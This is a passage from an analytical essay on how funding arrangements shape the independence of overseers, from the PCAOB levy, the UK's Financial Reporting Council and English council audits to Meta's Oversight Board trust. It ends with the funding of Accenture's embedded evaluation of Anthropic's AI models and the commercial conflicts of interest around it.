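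Multi-year funding does not stop a company from asking about access before it agrees to pay, as Enron did. A binding five-year contract could have stopped Enron from withdrawing in the second year over a rule it disliked, but the company could still have demanded access as a condition of signing.

Outsiders would also have struggled to detect such a bargain. Accountancy Age's *IASB fails to name all donors* reports that corporate backers gave the IASB about $6 million in one year, and that the five biggest accounting firms had pledged $5 million for the five years to 2005. Five donors remained anonymous. The IASB denied trying to be secretive, according to Accountancy Age's *IASB says it is independent of corporate influence* (2002), but readers could not check whether an anonymous donor later got a favourable rule. Under a levy, the law identifies the payers and a formula sets what they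 owe.

### How the American levy works

Justia's *§7219. Funding* (2021) reproduces section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which sets out the calculation. The PCAOB first adopts a budget for the coming year, then subtracts the registration and annual fees that accounting firms pay. Listed companies pay most of the rest through an "accounting support fee". Brokers and dealers also contribute, under an amendment that Congress passed in 2010. Leaving aside differences between classes of company, each listed company pays

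total due from companies × (V/M).

Here V is the company's average stock market value over the previous 12 months, and M is the same average for all the paying companies combined. Companies owe $280.3 million for 2026, and brokers and dealers owe $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. If the paying companies were worth $50 trillion in total, a company worth $10 billion would owe about $56,000.

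This formula protects the PCAOB's income from a fall in share prices. If every company lost half its value, each one's proportion of the total would stay the same, and the board would collect as much as before. A charge per passenger, like the ferry inspectorate's, brings in less when passenger numbers fall.

Large companies pay most of the PCAOB's fee. When the PCAOB sent its first bills, to more than 8,500 companies, the largest 1,000 owed 87% of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*. Just under two-thirds of all the companies billed owed $1,000 or less.

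Companies cannot safely refuse to pay the PCAOB's charges. FindLaw's *SEC Publishes Proposed PCAOB Rules For Funding* describes the collection rules that the board proposed in 2003. A company that did not pay would violate securities law and could face civil or criminal penalties. The rules also restricted auditors from giving such a company an unqualified opinion, the clean report that investors expect. A company that withheld $56,000 would therefore risk far more than it saved. Companies could ask the board to correct a mistaken bill.

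Section 109 also limits the board's own financial incentives. Fines fund scholarships for accounting students, so the board does not gain money by finding more violations. It may raise money in other ways, such as by selling publications, but only if the SEC judges that this would not endanger the board's actual or perceived independence.

The same section gave the FASB its own compulsory fee to provide an "independent, stable source of funding". The SEC reviews that fee, but only the PCAOB needs SEC approval for its whole budget, so Congress gave the accounting rule-maker somewhat more financial freedom than the audit regulator.

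### Companies still pay their own auditors

The levy pays for the PCAOB and the FASB, while companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them. The Senate Banking Committee acknowledged "arguably an inherent conflict" in this arrangement but considered the growth of consulting a more serious problem. Accounting firms were earning an average of $2.69 in other fees for every $1.00 in audit fees, according to data companies had reported to the SEC.

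Consulting gives a company a way to punish an auditor without dismissing it. Suppose a company pays its auditor $1 million for the audit and $2.69 million for consulting. After an unwelcome audit opinion, managers could cancel the consulting and cut the auditor's income from the company by 73%. John Biggs, the head of a large pension fund, told the committee that a company's board was formally responsible for hiring the auditor, but managers controlled nearly all the other work. A guarantee that covered only the audit contract would therefore have left most of the auditor's income from the company at risk.

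The 2002 law limited the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited, but auditors still depended on those companies for their audit fees. The PCAOB's inspections are a partial check on that dependence, much as backchecks were in Gujarat, and they work better if the inspectors do not depend on the same companies for their own budget.

### What yearly approval leaves open

Companies cannot withhold the fee, but the SEC can refuse to approve the budget, and section 109 sets no minimum. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes its review of the 2026 budget. The PCAOB outlined its plans in March 2025. The SEC responded with general guidance, reviewed a preliminary budget and, on 26 November, sent comments in a "passback" letter. The PCAOB adopted its budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026, three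 weeks after the budget year began.

The SEC can influence the board's budget long before it votes. If the board expects the SEC to reject $400 million, it may ask for $362 million, which the SEC can then approve in full. Outsiders therefore learn little about the SEC's influence from the number of budgets it rejects.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins put the PCAOB's approved 2026 budget at $362.1 million in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026), and called the budget an "initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission". The table shows the main changes, using figures from Thomson Reuters and CFO Dive.

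| Item | 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $362.1 million | 9.4% lower |
| Fee paid by companies, brokers and dealers | $306 million | 18.4% lower |
| Staff at the end of the year | 817 | 5% lower |
| Chair's pay | – | 52% lower |
| Other board members' pay | – | 42% lower |

The fee fell about twice as fast as the budget, so the budget better shows what the board lost. Thomson Reuters described the 9.4% budget cut as "not insignificant" but not major. Board members' pay was cut much more, which Atkins said brought it closer to "the ethos of public service". PCAOB members evidently lack the protection from pay cuts that the US Constitution gives sitting judges.

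The cuts show that a levy alone does not protect a regulator from a supervisor who wants to shrink it, though the figures do not show that the SEC was punishing the board for its inspections. In Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*, the board's acting chair, George Botic, defended the PCAOB as a cost-effective way to protect investors, but said it must also be a good steward of the money it receives. Neither he nor Atkins linked the cuts to a particular finding, and a chairman may want a smaller regulator because he thinks it wasteful or too intrusive.

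The SEC has other controls over the board besides approving its budget. It can remove a board member for cause, block or change the board's rules, and cancel or reduce the board's penalties. The SEC would keep these powers even if the board's budget were guaranteed.

Disputes over the federal budget can affect the PCAOB, even though the law says its fees are not public money. The SEC was late sending the PCAOB its passback letter on the board's budget because the SEC's own funding had lapsed in October and early November 2025. The White House budget office also applied sequestration, a system of automatic federal spending cuts, to the board, which had to hold back $22.8 million in 2025 and $20.6 million in 2026. The 2025 money became available in 2026, so sequestration mostly delayed spending.

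The PCAOB's funding is still more independent than it would be if audit firms decided whether to renew it. The board inspects audit firms, not the SEC itself, so the SEC has less reason to punish it for an honest inspection. In the earlier renewal model, with yearly renewal and a 50% chance of retaliation, the expected loss from an adverse report was $9.0 million. If a more neutral supervisor had a 20% chance of retaliating, the expected loss would fall to $3.6 million, less than the $5.9 million expected with five years left on a contract with the audited party.

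These probabilities are invented, and the SEC could become less neutral if audit firms or companies lobbied it successfully. Still, the calculation suggests that giving the renewal decision to someone with a smaller stake in the findings can help more than making the same payer decide less often.

### Britain's partly voluntary levy

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) oversees auditors in the United Kingdom and sets governance standards for large companies. In 2018 the business ministry (BEIS) published Sir John Kingman's *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council*, which was critical of the FRC. About half of the FRC's £36.3 million budget came from voluntary payments by companies and other organisations that prepare accounts. Accountancy bodies paid roughly the other half under a mixture of contracts and legal duties.

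Kingman called the voluntary payments "seriously inappropriate" and saw a clear danger that they would weaken the FRC's incentive to "bite the hand that feeds". But his chapter on funding gives no example of a company that stopped paying after the FRC criticised it. His review is therefore weaker evidence of retaliation than the testimony about withheld funds that the US Senate heard in 2002.

Two parliamentary committees had accused the FRC of timidity and of being too close to the people it regulated. Kingman thought that some critics exaggerated, but he agreed that the FRC had generally been too consensual. Voluntary funding may have contributed to this. So may several other weaknesses that he found:

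- The FRC's board mostly chose its own new members.
- Between 2016 and 2018 the FRC advertised only one of 21 vacancies on its board and councils in the national press, and it sometimes recruited through the alumni networks of the largest audit firms.
- A government direction told the FRC to delegate as much work as possible to industry bodies.

A compulsory levy would not have fixed any of these problems. A board drawn from former partners of the big audit firms might be lenient with those firms even if its income were secure.

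Kingman recommended a statutory levy, which companies could no longer have refused to pay, but he also wanted ministers to set the regulator's budget each year. His plan would have resembled the American arrangement, with a minister in place of the SEC.

Kingman wanted to limit ministers' control over how the regulator spent its money. Although the FRC received no money from taxpayers, the government had begun requiring its approval for any FRC appointment with a salary above £100,000. Half of the existing staff earned more than that. Kingman thought the requirement would make the regulator steadily less effective, because it could not hire the right experts quickly.

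### The state of reform

Companies' payments to the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) still have no statutory basis. The FRC's *Funding* explains that the Companies Act 2006 requires the audit profession to contribute, while other groups pay under arrangements agreed with the government. The FRC bases its charges on market value for listed companies, turnover for large private companies and spending for public bodies. Pension schemes with at least 5,000 members pay £3.40 per 100 members.

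According to the FRC's *Insurance Levy 2025-26* (2025), ministers may make these payments compulsory by regulation, under a 2004 law, if the present arrangements prove unworkable. This power makes a boycott less attractive. One large company that refused to pay would do little damage, and if many refused, a minister could compel them all.

But the FRC cannot use the reserve power itself. It would have to persuade a minister to impose a charge on companies when they were angriest with their regulator, and a minister who sympathised with them could delay. The power therefore protects the FRC against companies only while the FRC has the government's support.

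In 2018, after the construction company Carillion and the retailer BHS had collapsed, the government began planning a wider reform that would have replaced the FRC with a stronger authority. *Regulation Regression* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that the Labour government revived the bill in 2024 and dropped it in January 2026. The minister responsible, Blair McDougall, said that the reform would add to businesses' costs, that the need for it was less pressing than before, and that parliamentary time was short. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called these reasons "specious" and blamed poor prioritisation.

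The government still intends to put the FRC on a statutory footing "as soon as parliamentary time allows", according to ICAEW's *Government abandons audit reform bill*. Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026) reports that the FRC welcomed this promise and said the change would also address gaps in its powers to obtain information. In November the Treasury decided against a similar change for actuaries, the specialists who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds. Professional Pensions' *Government confirms it will not move forward with actuarial regulation reform* (2026) reports that the FRC will continue to oversee them under a voluntary contract.

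McDougall also argued that audits and their regulation had improved considerably since Carillion collapsed. If he is right, the FRC improved while still relying partly on voluntary payments. However, a minister who is abandoning a reform has a reason to say it is no longer needed. The FRC may also have worked harder because the government was threatening to replace it, in which case the improvement would be poor evidence that voluntary funding is safe once the threat has gone.

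### When the payer can choose its regulator

A compulsory fee gives a regulator little security if the payer can switch regulators, as the ferry company could when it had three licensed inspectorates to choose from. British audit regulation may have this problem, because four professional bodies register audit firms and carry out some tasks delegated by the FRC. If a large firm could easily move between bodies, a strict body would risk losing a member and its fees.

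The law limits what a firm could gain by moving to a more lenient professional body. According to the FRC, each body must pay for the regulatory work on its registered auditors that the FRC does not delegate. A firm that moved would therefore still face the FRC's inspections, and its new body would have to help pay for them. This limit does not cover the delegated tasks. Kingman complained that some of Britain's most important firms were still, in effect, regulated by their own trade association.

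American law gives the auditors of listed companies no alternative to the PCAOB. Congress also applied the rules to foreign accounting firms that audit companies selling shares to American investors. The Senate Banking Committee reasoned that exempting these firms would create a significant loophole. With an exemption, a company might have been able to avoid the board's inspections by hiring a foreign auditor.

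### The accountability objection

The strongest objection to a guaranteed levy is that it lets unelected officials take money from companies that cannot refuse. Atkins compared the PCAOB's fee to a tax in a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). He called SEC oversight a "crucial check on the considerable authority" the board has over audit firms.

Section 109 would provide only a weak limit without that oversight. It caps the fees at the expenses the board can recover, so the PCAOB cannot collect more than it plans to spend, but the board could still plan to spend too much. If it doubled its budget, the permitted fees would roughly double.

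Those who want the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to have a smaller budget are likely to have more influence than those who would benefit from a larger one. The 1,000 largest companies paid most of the original fee, so each had a clear reason to complain about the cost. The benefit of better audits is spread over millions of investors, most of whom have probably never heard of the PCAOB. A supervisor that listened mainly to complaints could cut the budget too far while believing it was protecting the public from waste.

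Overseers can hold an auditor accountable for its work without controlling its money. Kingman called the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the British central government, a near monopoly with limited scrutiny and accountability. In the year to March 2018 the head of the NAO certified 370 sets of accounts, but the law required the FRC to supervise only the 62 that came under company law. The FRC could inspect the other audits only if the NAO's head asked it to, and it reported the results of individual inspections privately.

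Kingman recommended that the regulator inspect all the NAO's financial audits and publish its findings. Such inspections could expose careless work without letting ministers threaten the NAO's budget. But someone would still have to judge whether the NAO spends its money well, because an auditor can do excellent work at twice the necessary cost.

One compromise would let the overseer cut the budget, but only slowly. The PCAOB's budget was $399.7 million in 2025. If the law had limited cuts to 5% a year, the SEC could have cut about $20 million in 2026, roughly half of what it actually cut. It could still have reduced the budget by 23% over five years if it kept thinking the board was wasteful. The limit would leave the final decision with the SEC, but give the board more time to finish inspections, defend its work and perhaps outlast a hostile SEC chairman.

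A legislature can remove even this protection by changing the law, but it would have to do so openly and would probably need more votes than a regulator needs to cut a budget.

### English councils and the price of an audit

Local audit in England shows that an auditor can be well protected from the organisation it audits and still have too little money to do the job. The Audit Commission, a national public body, used to appoint the auditors of English councils. The government announced in 2010 that it would abolish the commission, and a new system took full effect in April 2018.

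Under the new system councils and police bodies could appoint their own auditors, but 484 of the 494 eligible bodies asked a central organisation, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), to do it for them, according to Kingman's review for BEIS. They joined for five years, during which PSAA chose the auditors and set a scale of fees. A council that disliked its auditor's report therefore could not dismiss the firm or negotiate a lower fee.

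This arrangement resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but the researchers there paid nearly twice the ordinary price and backchecked the results, while the central body in England concentrated on reducing costs. Fees fell by 55% over two stages between 2012/13 and 2017/18, and PSAA then proposed a further cut of 23% for 2018/19. Together, these cuts would reduce a £100,000 fee to about £34,700.

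The amount available for auditors' work may have fallen less steeply than the fees. PSAA attributed part of the 55% fall to the Audit Commission's smaller size and role, including the closure of its inspection services, so some of the old fees had presumably paid for work other than audits. The later cut of 23% is more worrying, since PSAA could make it only because audit firms had bid lower prices for the contracts.

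Lower prices do not necessarily mean worse audits, because firms might have become more efficient or might have been making large profits under the old contracts. But Kingman had "serious concern" that the system was putting cost before quality. CIPFA, the professional body for public finance accountants, had also warned publicly that fees were too low.

The work was also becoming harder. Many councils were under severe financial pressure, and some had begun risky commercial ventures. Besides auditing the accounts, a council's auditor must report on whether the council has proper arrangements to get value for money and whether its finances are sustainable. If a struggling council has bought shopping centres, for example, its auditor may need to examine loans and property values that the council would not have had on its books ten years earlier.

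PSAA could easily mistake a cut in audit quality for a saving, because it knew exactly how much each audit cost but had little independent information about how good it was. The FRC did not yet have a legal route for sharing its inspection results with PSAA, and it was not due to begin inspecting the larger council audits until April 2019.

A secure appointment protects an auditor from the council and makes it more willing to report problems, but it cannot make up for a fee too low to cover the work of finding them. Suppose the fee covers only enough work to find 40% of the problems that exist, and the protected auditor reports 90% of those it finds. Outsiders then learn of 36% of the problems, compared with 48% from the threatened but better-funded auditor in the earlier example.

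Low fees were only one possible cause of weak local audits. Kingman also criticised the system for dividing responsibility among several organisations, none of which looked for problems nationwide. The FRC could take enforcement action against a local auditor only for misconduct, a narrower test than it applied to company auditors. Most local bodies did not have to change auditors after a set period. If inspectors had found poor audits, it would have been difficult to tell how far low fees had caused them.

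Councils in PSAA's scheme could be compared with hospital trusts and other health bodies, which appointed their own auditors and could not join the scheme. If the health bodies' audits were equally cheap but worse, central appointment would probably be improving council audits. The comparison would not be conclusive, because hospitals and councils own different assets and face different financial rules.

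Councils also kept some collective power over PSAA. None could punish its own auditor during the five years, but each could leave the scheme afterwards. If PSAA had doubled its fees to pay for more demanding audits, many councils might have left and hired cheaper firms themselves. Because councils joined while fees were falling, the high membership in 2018 does not show that they would support an expensive scheme.

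Kingman proposed that a new body with a clear duty to secure quality should appoint auditors, agree their fees and inspect their audits. If its inspectors found that auditors were skipping important work because the fees were too low, it could raise the fees and check in later inspections whether the extra money had improved the audits.

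## Private oversight bodies funded by trusts and binding contracts

Listed companies are legally required to pay the American levy, but no law requires a company to fund an overseer it created voluntarily. Such a company can still limit its own power by paying in advance or by signing a contract it cannot easily leave. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, paid in advance when it created its Oversight Board.

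The Board decides whether particular posts should stay on Meta's platforms. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) reports that it has decided more than 200 cases since 2020. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta must respond to its recommendations on wider policy within 60 days but does not have to follow them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The Board does not audit accounts, but it examines and publicly reports on the conduct of the company that has funded it.

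### How the trust works

Facebook (now Meta) set up a trust for the Board in October 2019. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) said the trust would help the Board make decisions independently. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which holds money for a stated aim rather than for particular people, as an ordinary trust does. Its aim is to run independent bodies that review decisions about online content. Business Law Today (2019) explained that Delaware law lets the founder of such a trust divide the work among several trustees.

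Under the current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta pays money to a corporate trustee, a bank or trust company that holds and invests it. Three to six individual trustees decide how much to release to a separate company, owned by the trust, which runs the Board. The individual trustees also manage that company, so they control the money before and after the transfer.

Meta cannot reclaim what it has paid into the trust. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining money must go to organisations that protect free expression, which Meta and the trustees would choose together. Meta may exchange the trust's assets for others, a right that exists for tax reasons, but the trustees must first be satisfied that the new assets are worth as much as the old ones.

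The trustees may amend the agreement with Meta's consent, but only as far as they think necessary or advisable to carry out the trust's purpose. They have done so several times. Under the 2020 version (Facebook, 2020), the company could remove the trustees' chair from that role only for breaking its rules, and only if the corporate trustee agreed. The current version requires no such reason, but a majority of the other individual trustees must agree.

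### Who chooses the trustees

Meta appoints the trustees. A trustee's first term lasts two years, and each later term lasts three. Meta may direct a trustee to resign, with or without cause, in the last six months of any term and again early in each new term. Trustees earn $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation since 2019, so one who hopes for another three-year term has at least $600,000 at stake. Although Meta cannot access the trust's money, it can decide every two or three years whether to keep the trustees who spend it.

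Meta has some indirect influence over the Board through the trustees, whom it chose and may replace. Meta tells the public that it cannot fire Board members, but the trustees can, and they also decide whether a member serves another term.

Meta would find it much harder to punish the Board by getting trustees to drop a member than by refusing to pay. The agreement makes protecting the Board's independent judgement a vital part of the trustees' role, and a trustee who dropped a member merely to please Meta would probably breach a legal duty. Meta also cannot stop the trust from working by leaving trustee posts empty. If a vacancy reduces the number of individual trustees below three and Meta does not fill it within 90 days, a serving trustee can ask a court to do so.

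### How much Meta has paid and promised

Meta has announced four rounds of funding.

| Date | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | Six years |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year | Three years |
| May 2026 | $13 million, reportedly | To keep the Board running through 2028 |

Lawfare gives the six-year period for the first payment, and Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) gives the three-year period for the second. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) cites Reuters for the 2024 commitment. According to MediaPost, Reuters also reported the size of the 2026 payment, which the Board's announcement did not include.

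The first payment averaged about $22 million a year and the second $50 million, but the periods they covered overlap, so these figures are not the Board's yearly budgets. Meta added money in 2022, when about half of the original six years remained, and again in 2024, before the next three years were over. The Board therefore often had several years of funding ahead of it, as it would under a rolling contract. Unlike a party to a rolling contract, Meta had no fixed date for deciding whether to add more money, and the trust agreement did not require it to decide at all.

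In the Oversight Board's announcement of the 2022 payment, Stephen Neal, who chaired the trust, called the renewed funding a "vote of confidence" in the Board's work. A funder that pays to show confidence can also withhold money to show disapproval, and guaranteed funding should remove that pressure.

### What Meta may decline to add

The trust agreement obliges nobody to contribute more money, with one small exception. Meta must pay for liability insurance for the managers of the company that runs the Board if the trust cannot afford it. The trustees may recommend further funding, but Meta has complete discretion to refuse.

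Money that Meta has promised but not yet paid is less secure than money in the trust. In April 2026, Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company had committed to funding the Board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". But a source familiar with the Board said Meta had paid only half of a reduced sum for 2028, while the two sides discussed the Board's future. The trust agreement could not protect the other half, because it covers money only once the trust has received it. Unless a separate contract obliged Meta to pay, the Board was relying on a promise, as the international accounting rule-makers did when Enron apparently pledged money and never paid it.

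The agreement describes the trust as perpetual, but Meta has never given it enough capital to support the Board permanently. At an assumed return of 4% a year above inflation, the trust would need $750 million to spend $30 million every year without shrinking. The payments of 2019 and 2022 came to $280 million, which would last about 12 years at the same rates of spending and return. The trust therefore works as a budget paid in advance, and it protects the Board only until the money runs out.

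The corporate trustee must send Meta the trust's accounts every month. The agreement gives a legitimate reason for this, which is that Meta is a listed company and has to report its own finances. But the accounts also let Meta enter any negotiation knowing how long the Board can operate without new money.

### The cuts of 2026

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. According to the report's unnamed sources, Meta had already reduced the Board's funding significantly that year and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Tech Brew's summary of the report added that ending all funding was not Meta's preferred option, but that it was unclear what the Board would have to change to get more funding.

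The reports do not give Meta's yearly payments, so it isn't clear whether these cuts broke its promise of at least $30 million a year. If Meta had been paying $45 million, for example, it could have cut a third of the Board's income and still kept the promise.

On 28 May the Board announced the new payment. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, wrote that the money would go into the irrevocable trust and secure the Board's operations through 2028. He did not promise funding for later years. It is also unclear whether the reported $13 million included the unpaid half of the 2028 money.

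The cuts followed the Board's public criticism of Meta in April 2025, when it objected to the company's decision to end fact-checking in the US and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The timing is consistent with retaliation but is weak evidence of it, because Meta had announced those changes in January and had already begun moving away from the kind of moderation the Board oversees. Platformer also reported that Meta wanted to save money for its AI infrastructure, and Engadget noted that Nick Clegg, one of the Board's strongest supporters among Meta's executives, had left the company in 2025.

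A payer may therefore stop funding an overseer because it has lost interest, even if no report has angered it. This complicates one argument for long guarantees, because a delay helps in the renewal formula if the payer's anger fades, but its goodwill may fade too. A new chief executive may not resent the overseer his predecessor created but still not want to pay for it.

Meta can also weaken the Board without cutting its funding. Platformer's sources said that Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. Users can still appeal to the Board, but it would have less influence over new policies if Meta stopped asking for advice. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law-journal article, argues that the Board's decisions have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. The trust agreement gives this argument some support, since Meta commits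 in it only that it "intends" to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. Even a fully funded Board would be of little use if Meta stopped following its rulings.

### Did the Board become less critical before renewals?

Meta's Oversight Board has criticised the company shortly before receiving money from it. In May 2022, two months before Meta committed $150 million, the Board called the company's withdrawal of a request for advice about the war in Ukraine "disappointing". In early 2024, the year of Meta's next commitment, it criticised the company's rules on videos altered with AI, according to heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*.

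In March 2026, when its funding was in doubt, the Oversight Board criticised Community Notes, the system of user-written comments that had replaced Meta's fact-checkers in the US. It warned that the system was not a proper substitute for fact-checkers and could endanger human rights if Meta introduced it worldwide. Meta promised the Board extra money two months later.

The Oversight Board made one of its milder statements when its funding was relatively secure. In January 2025, soon after the three-year commitment, it welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking. Three months later, with the same commitment in place, it sharply criticised the new policies. Its response may have changed simply because it had taken time to study them.

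In a headline, Platformer accused the Board of giving Meta "a pass" on anti-trans posts and suggested that the Board might be becoming less independent. This is a journalist's judgement of a ruling, and it does not show that money influenced the ruling.

These examples do not show that the Board became less critical as renewals approached, but they are too few to rule that out. They also leave out anything the Board decided not to write. For instance, it may have criticised Community Notes while avoiding a subject that mattered more to Meta's executives.

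The Board could become more timid before a funding renewal without overturning a smaller share of Meta's decisions. Suppose it hears 20 cases in a year when its funding is secure and overturns Meta's decision in 12 of them. In the year before a renewal, it does the same, but chooses cases about obscure rules that Meta does not mind changing. The rate is 60% in both years. Researchers would do better to have readers rate how burdensome each ruling and recommendation would be for Meta, without telling them the dates. Even then, Meta's few renewals would provide little statistical evidence.

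The share of recommendations that Meta accepts is no better a measure. MediaPost reports that the Board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them. Engadget attributes a similar figure to the Board, but describes it as the share that led Meta to agree to at least some changes. A high figure could mean that the Board is influential, or that it asks mainly for things Meta is willing to do.

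### Contract terms that protect an auditing body

The Board's experience suggests what a company would have to promise in a contract to secure its overseer's funding. Suppose no law requires the ferry company to pay for an inspectorate, but it agrees to provide $4 million a year for five years. Several kinds of terms in the agreement affect how secure that funding is.

The agreement should state a minimum payment as a sum of money. If the company promised only "adequate" funding, it could cut the budget and argue that what remained was adequate. The minimum should be close to what the inspectorate spends, because the company can cut any funding above the minimum at will. It should also rise with inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, a fixed $4 million would buy about 11% less in the fifth year than in the first.

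Someone must be able to enforce the payments. The inspectorate could sue the company, but it may hesitate if it hopes for another contract. The ferry contract could instead let a passengers' association or a trade union bring a claim before an arbitrator, whose decision a court would enforce. The association does not depend on the company for money, so it has less to lose from a dispute.

Early payment reduces the need for enforcement. If the company had to pay each year's $4 million into a trust 12 months before the inspectorate needed it, the inspectorate would still have a year's income after a refusal to pay, while the arbitrator heard the case. Meta's trust provides this kind of protection once it receives the money, but the agreement sets no deadline for Meta's payments.

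The contract should require notice of a reduction in funding as well as of a complete withdrawal. Meta's warning about its plans after 2028 gave the Board more than two and a half years to prepare, but Meta had already cut the Board's funding for 2026. If the ferry contract required two years' notice only for ending the payments, the company could reduce them to a token sum without notice and claim that it had not ended them.

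Reserves give an auditing body time to look for other funders or to close in an orderly way. With $4 million in reserve, the inspectorate could work without income for a year at full strength or two years at half strength. However, the company might see the reserve in the accounts and pay $4 million less at the next renewal. The contract should therefore bar the company from deducting the reserve from later payments. In return, the company could reasonably ask for a cap on the reserve so that it doesn't have to fund continued accumulation.

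Additional payers would make the inspectorate less dependent on the ferry company. If ten companies paid equal shares and one left, the inspectorate would lose 10% of its income, which the other nine could replace by each paying 11% more. The protection would be weaker if one large company paid half, or if all ten disliked the same safety rule and threatened to leave together.

An existing funder should not be able to keep new ones out. Meta's trust has a purpose that covers online platforms in general, and the agreement allows other American companies to contribute. But Engadget reports that the Board cannot start working for other companies unless Meta agrees to change the governing documents. The Board began discussing this with Meta in autumn 2025, and some AI companies had privately expressed interest. By April 2026, Meta had not said whether it would agree.

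Meta has a plausible reason to hesitate, because it has given Board members confidential briefings and now competes with some of the AI companies they might advise. Confidentiality rules, or separate panels for each company, could deal with much of this problem. But a Board that has to find companies willing to submit to it may also be tempted to avoid rulings that would put them off, much as an accounting firm may be lenient to attract business.

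Finally, the contract should fix the date of the renewal decision well before the money runs out. Meta decided when to add money, so the Board could not know when its work would next affect its income. If the ferry company had to decide by the end of the third year whether to pay for years six to ten, the inspectorate would have at least two years of funding left when it learned the decision. Outsiders would also know when the inspectorate was under the most pressure and could examine its reports from those months more closely.

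The contract could require the inspectorate to publish its report within, say, 90 days of each inspection, so that the inspectorate could not hold back a damaging report until the company had signed.

None of these terms would oblige the company to sign a second contract, and stricter terms may discourage it from signing the first. Suppose ten ferry companies would accept inspectors whose funding they could cut at a year's notice, but only four would accept a guaranteed five-year contract. The stricter contract would make inspectors more independent at four companies and leave the other six without inspections. Passengers might be worse off, particularly if those six had the most dangerous ships. A law requiring every ferry company to pay for inspections would avoid this choice.

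## How frontier AI evaluators are funded now

Two leading AI companies have volunteered for outside scrutiny, as Meta did when it created its Oversight Board. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. By December both companies had named their first evaluators, on very different terms.

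### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, for embedded evaluation of its models. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Faculty will try to provoke the models into misbehaving, assess whether they behave as intended, and test the safeguards against misuse.

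Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it thinks pooled or government money should replace this arrangement in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. For now, Anthropic is an auditee that chose its own evaluator, negotiates the fee, pays it and can decline to renew. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the partnership is not exclusive and that Anthropic may bring in more evaluators. More evaluators could catch more problems, but Anthropic could also move work from a strict evaluator to a lenient one without dismissing the strict one.

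Anthropic and Accenture each "expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years. This is a forecast. Accenture's press release lists "expects" among the words that mark forward-looking statements, and warns that such statements are neither guarantees nor promises to meet a target. The release sets no minimum yearly payment, payment dates or notice period. Nothing in it would oblige Anthropic to spend $200 million a year rather than $50 million. The private contract may contain firmer terms.

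It is also unclear what the $1 billion would buy. Anthropic described it as building capacity for evaluation, while Accenture described it as investment in AI safety. Accenture's broader description could include money it spent on safety services for its own customers. Neither company described the $1 billion as a fee from Anthropic to Accenture.

Accenture would not depend heavily on a fee from Anthropic. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of the total, far below the 10% or 15% that auditing rules often treat as a threat to independence. It also has about 9,000 clients, some of whom might leave if it were caught hiding a dangerous fault. But Faculty and its managers may depend on the contract much more than Accenture as a whole does.

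### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture also makes money by helping other companies use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture.

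Anthropic could therefore punish Accenture without changing the evaluation contract, for example by favouring another consulting firm. American companies could put similar pressure on their auditors when they bought large amounts of consulting from them. The partnership also gives Accenture a reason to be lenient even if Anthropic never threatens it, because a report that Claude was unsafe could deter the customers who buy Claude services from Accenture. Guaranteeing the evaluation fee would not remove this conflict of interest.

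Accenture confirmed that the commercial deal lasts three years, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*. The deal would come up for renewal around the end of 2028, less than halfway through the five years of expected spending on evaluation. Accenture's evaluators could then be writing reports on Anthropic while their colleagues negotiate the next deal with the company.

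Anthropic has something to lose too, because Accenture is a big customer and a route to other customers. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). If Anthropic retaliated over a report, Accenture could recommend OpenAI's products to its clients instead. This should make Anthropic more cautious about retaliating, but Accenture still has its own interest in selling Claude.

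On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. According to the Straits Times, their minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant commercial business with it, and give it no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

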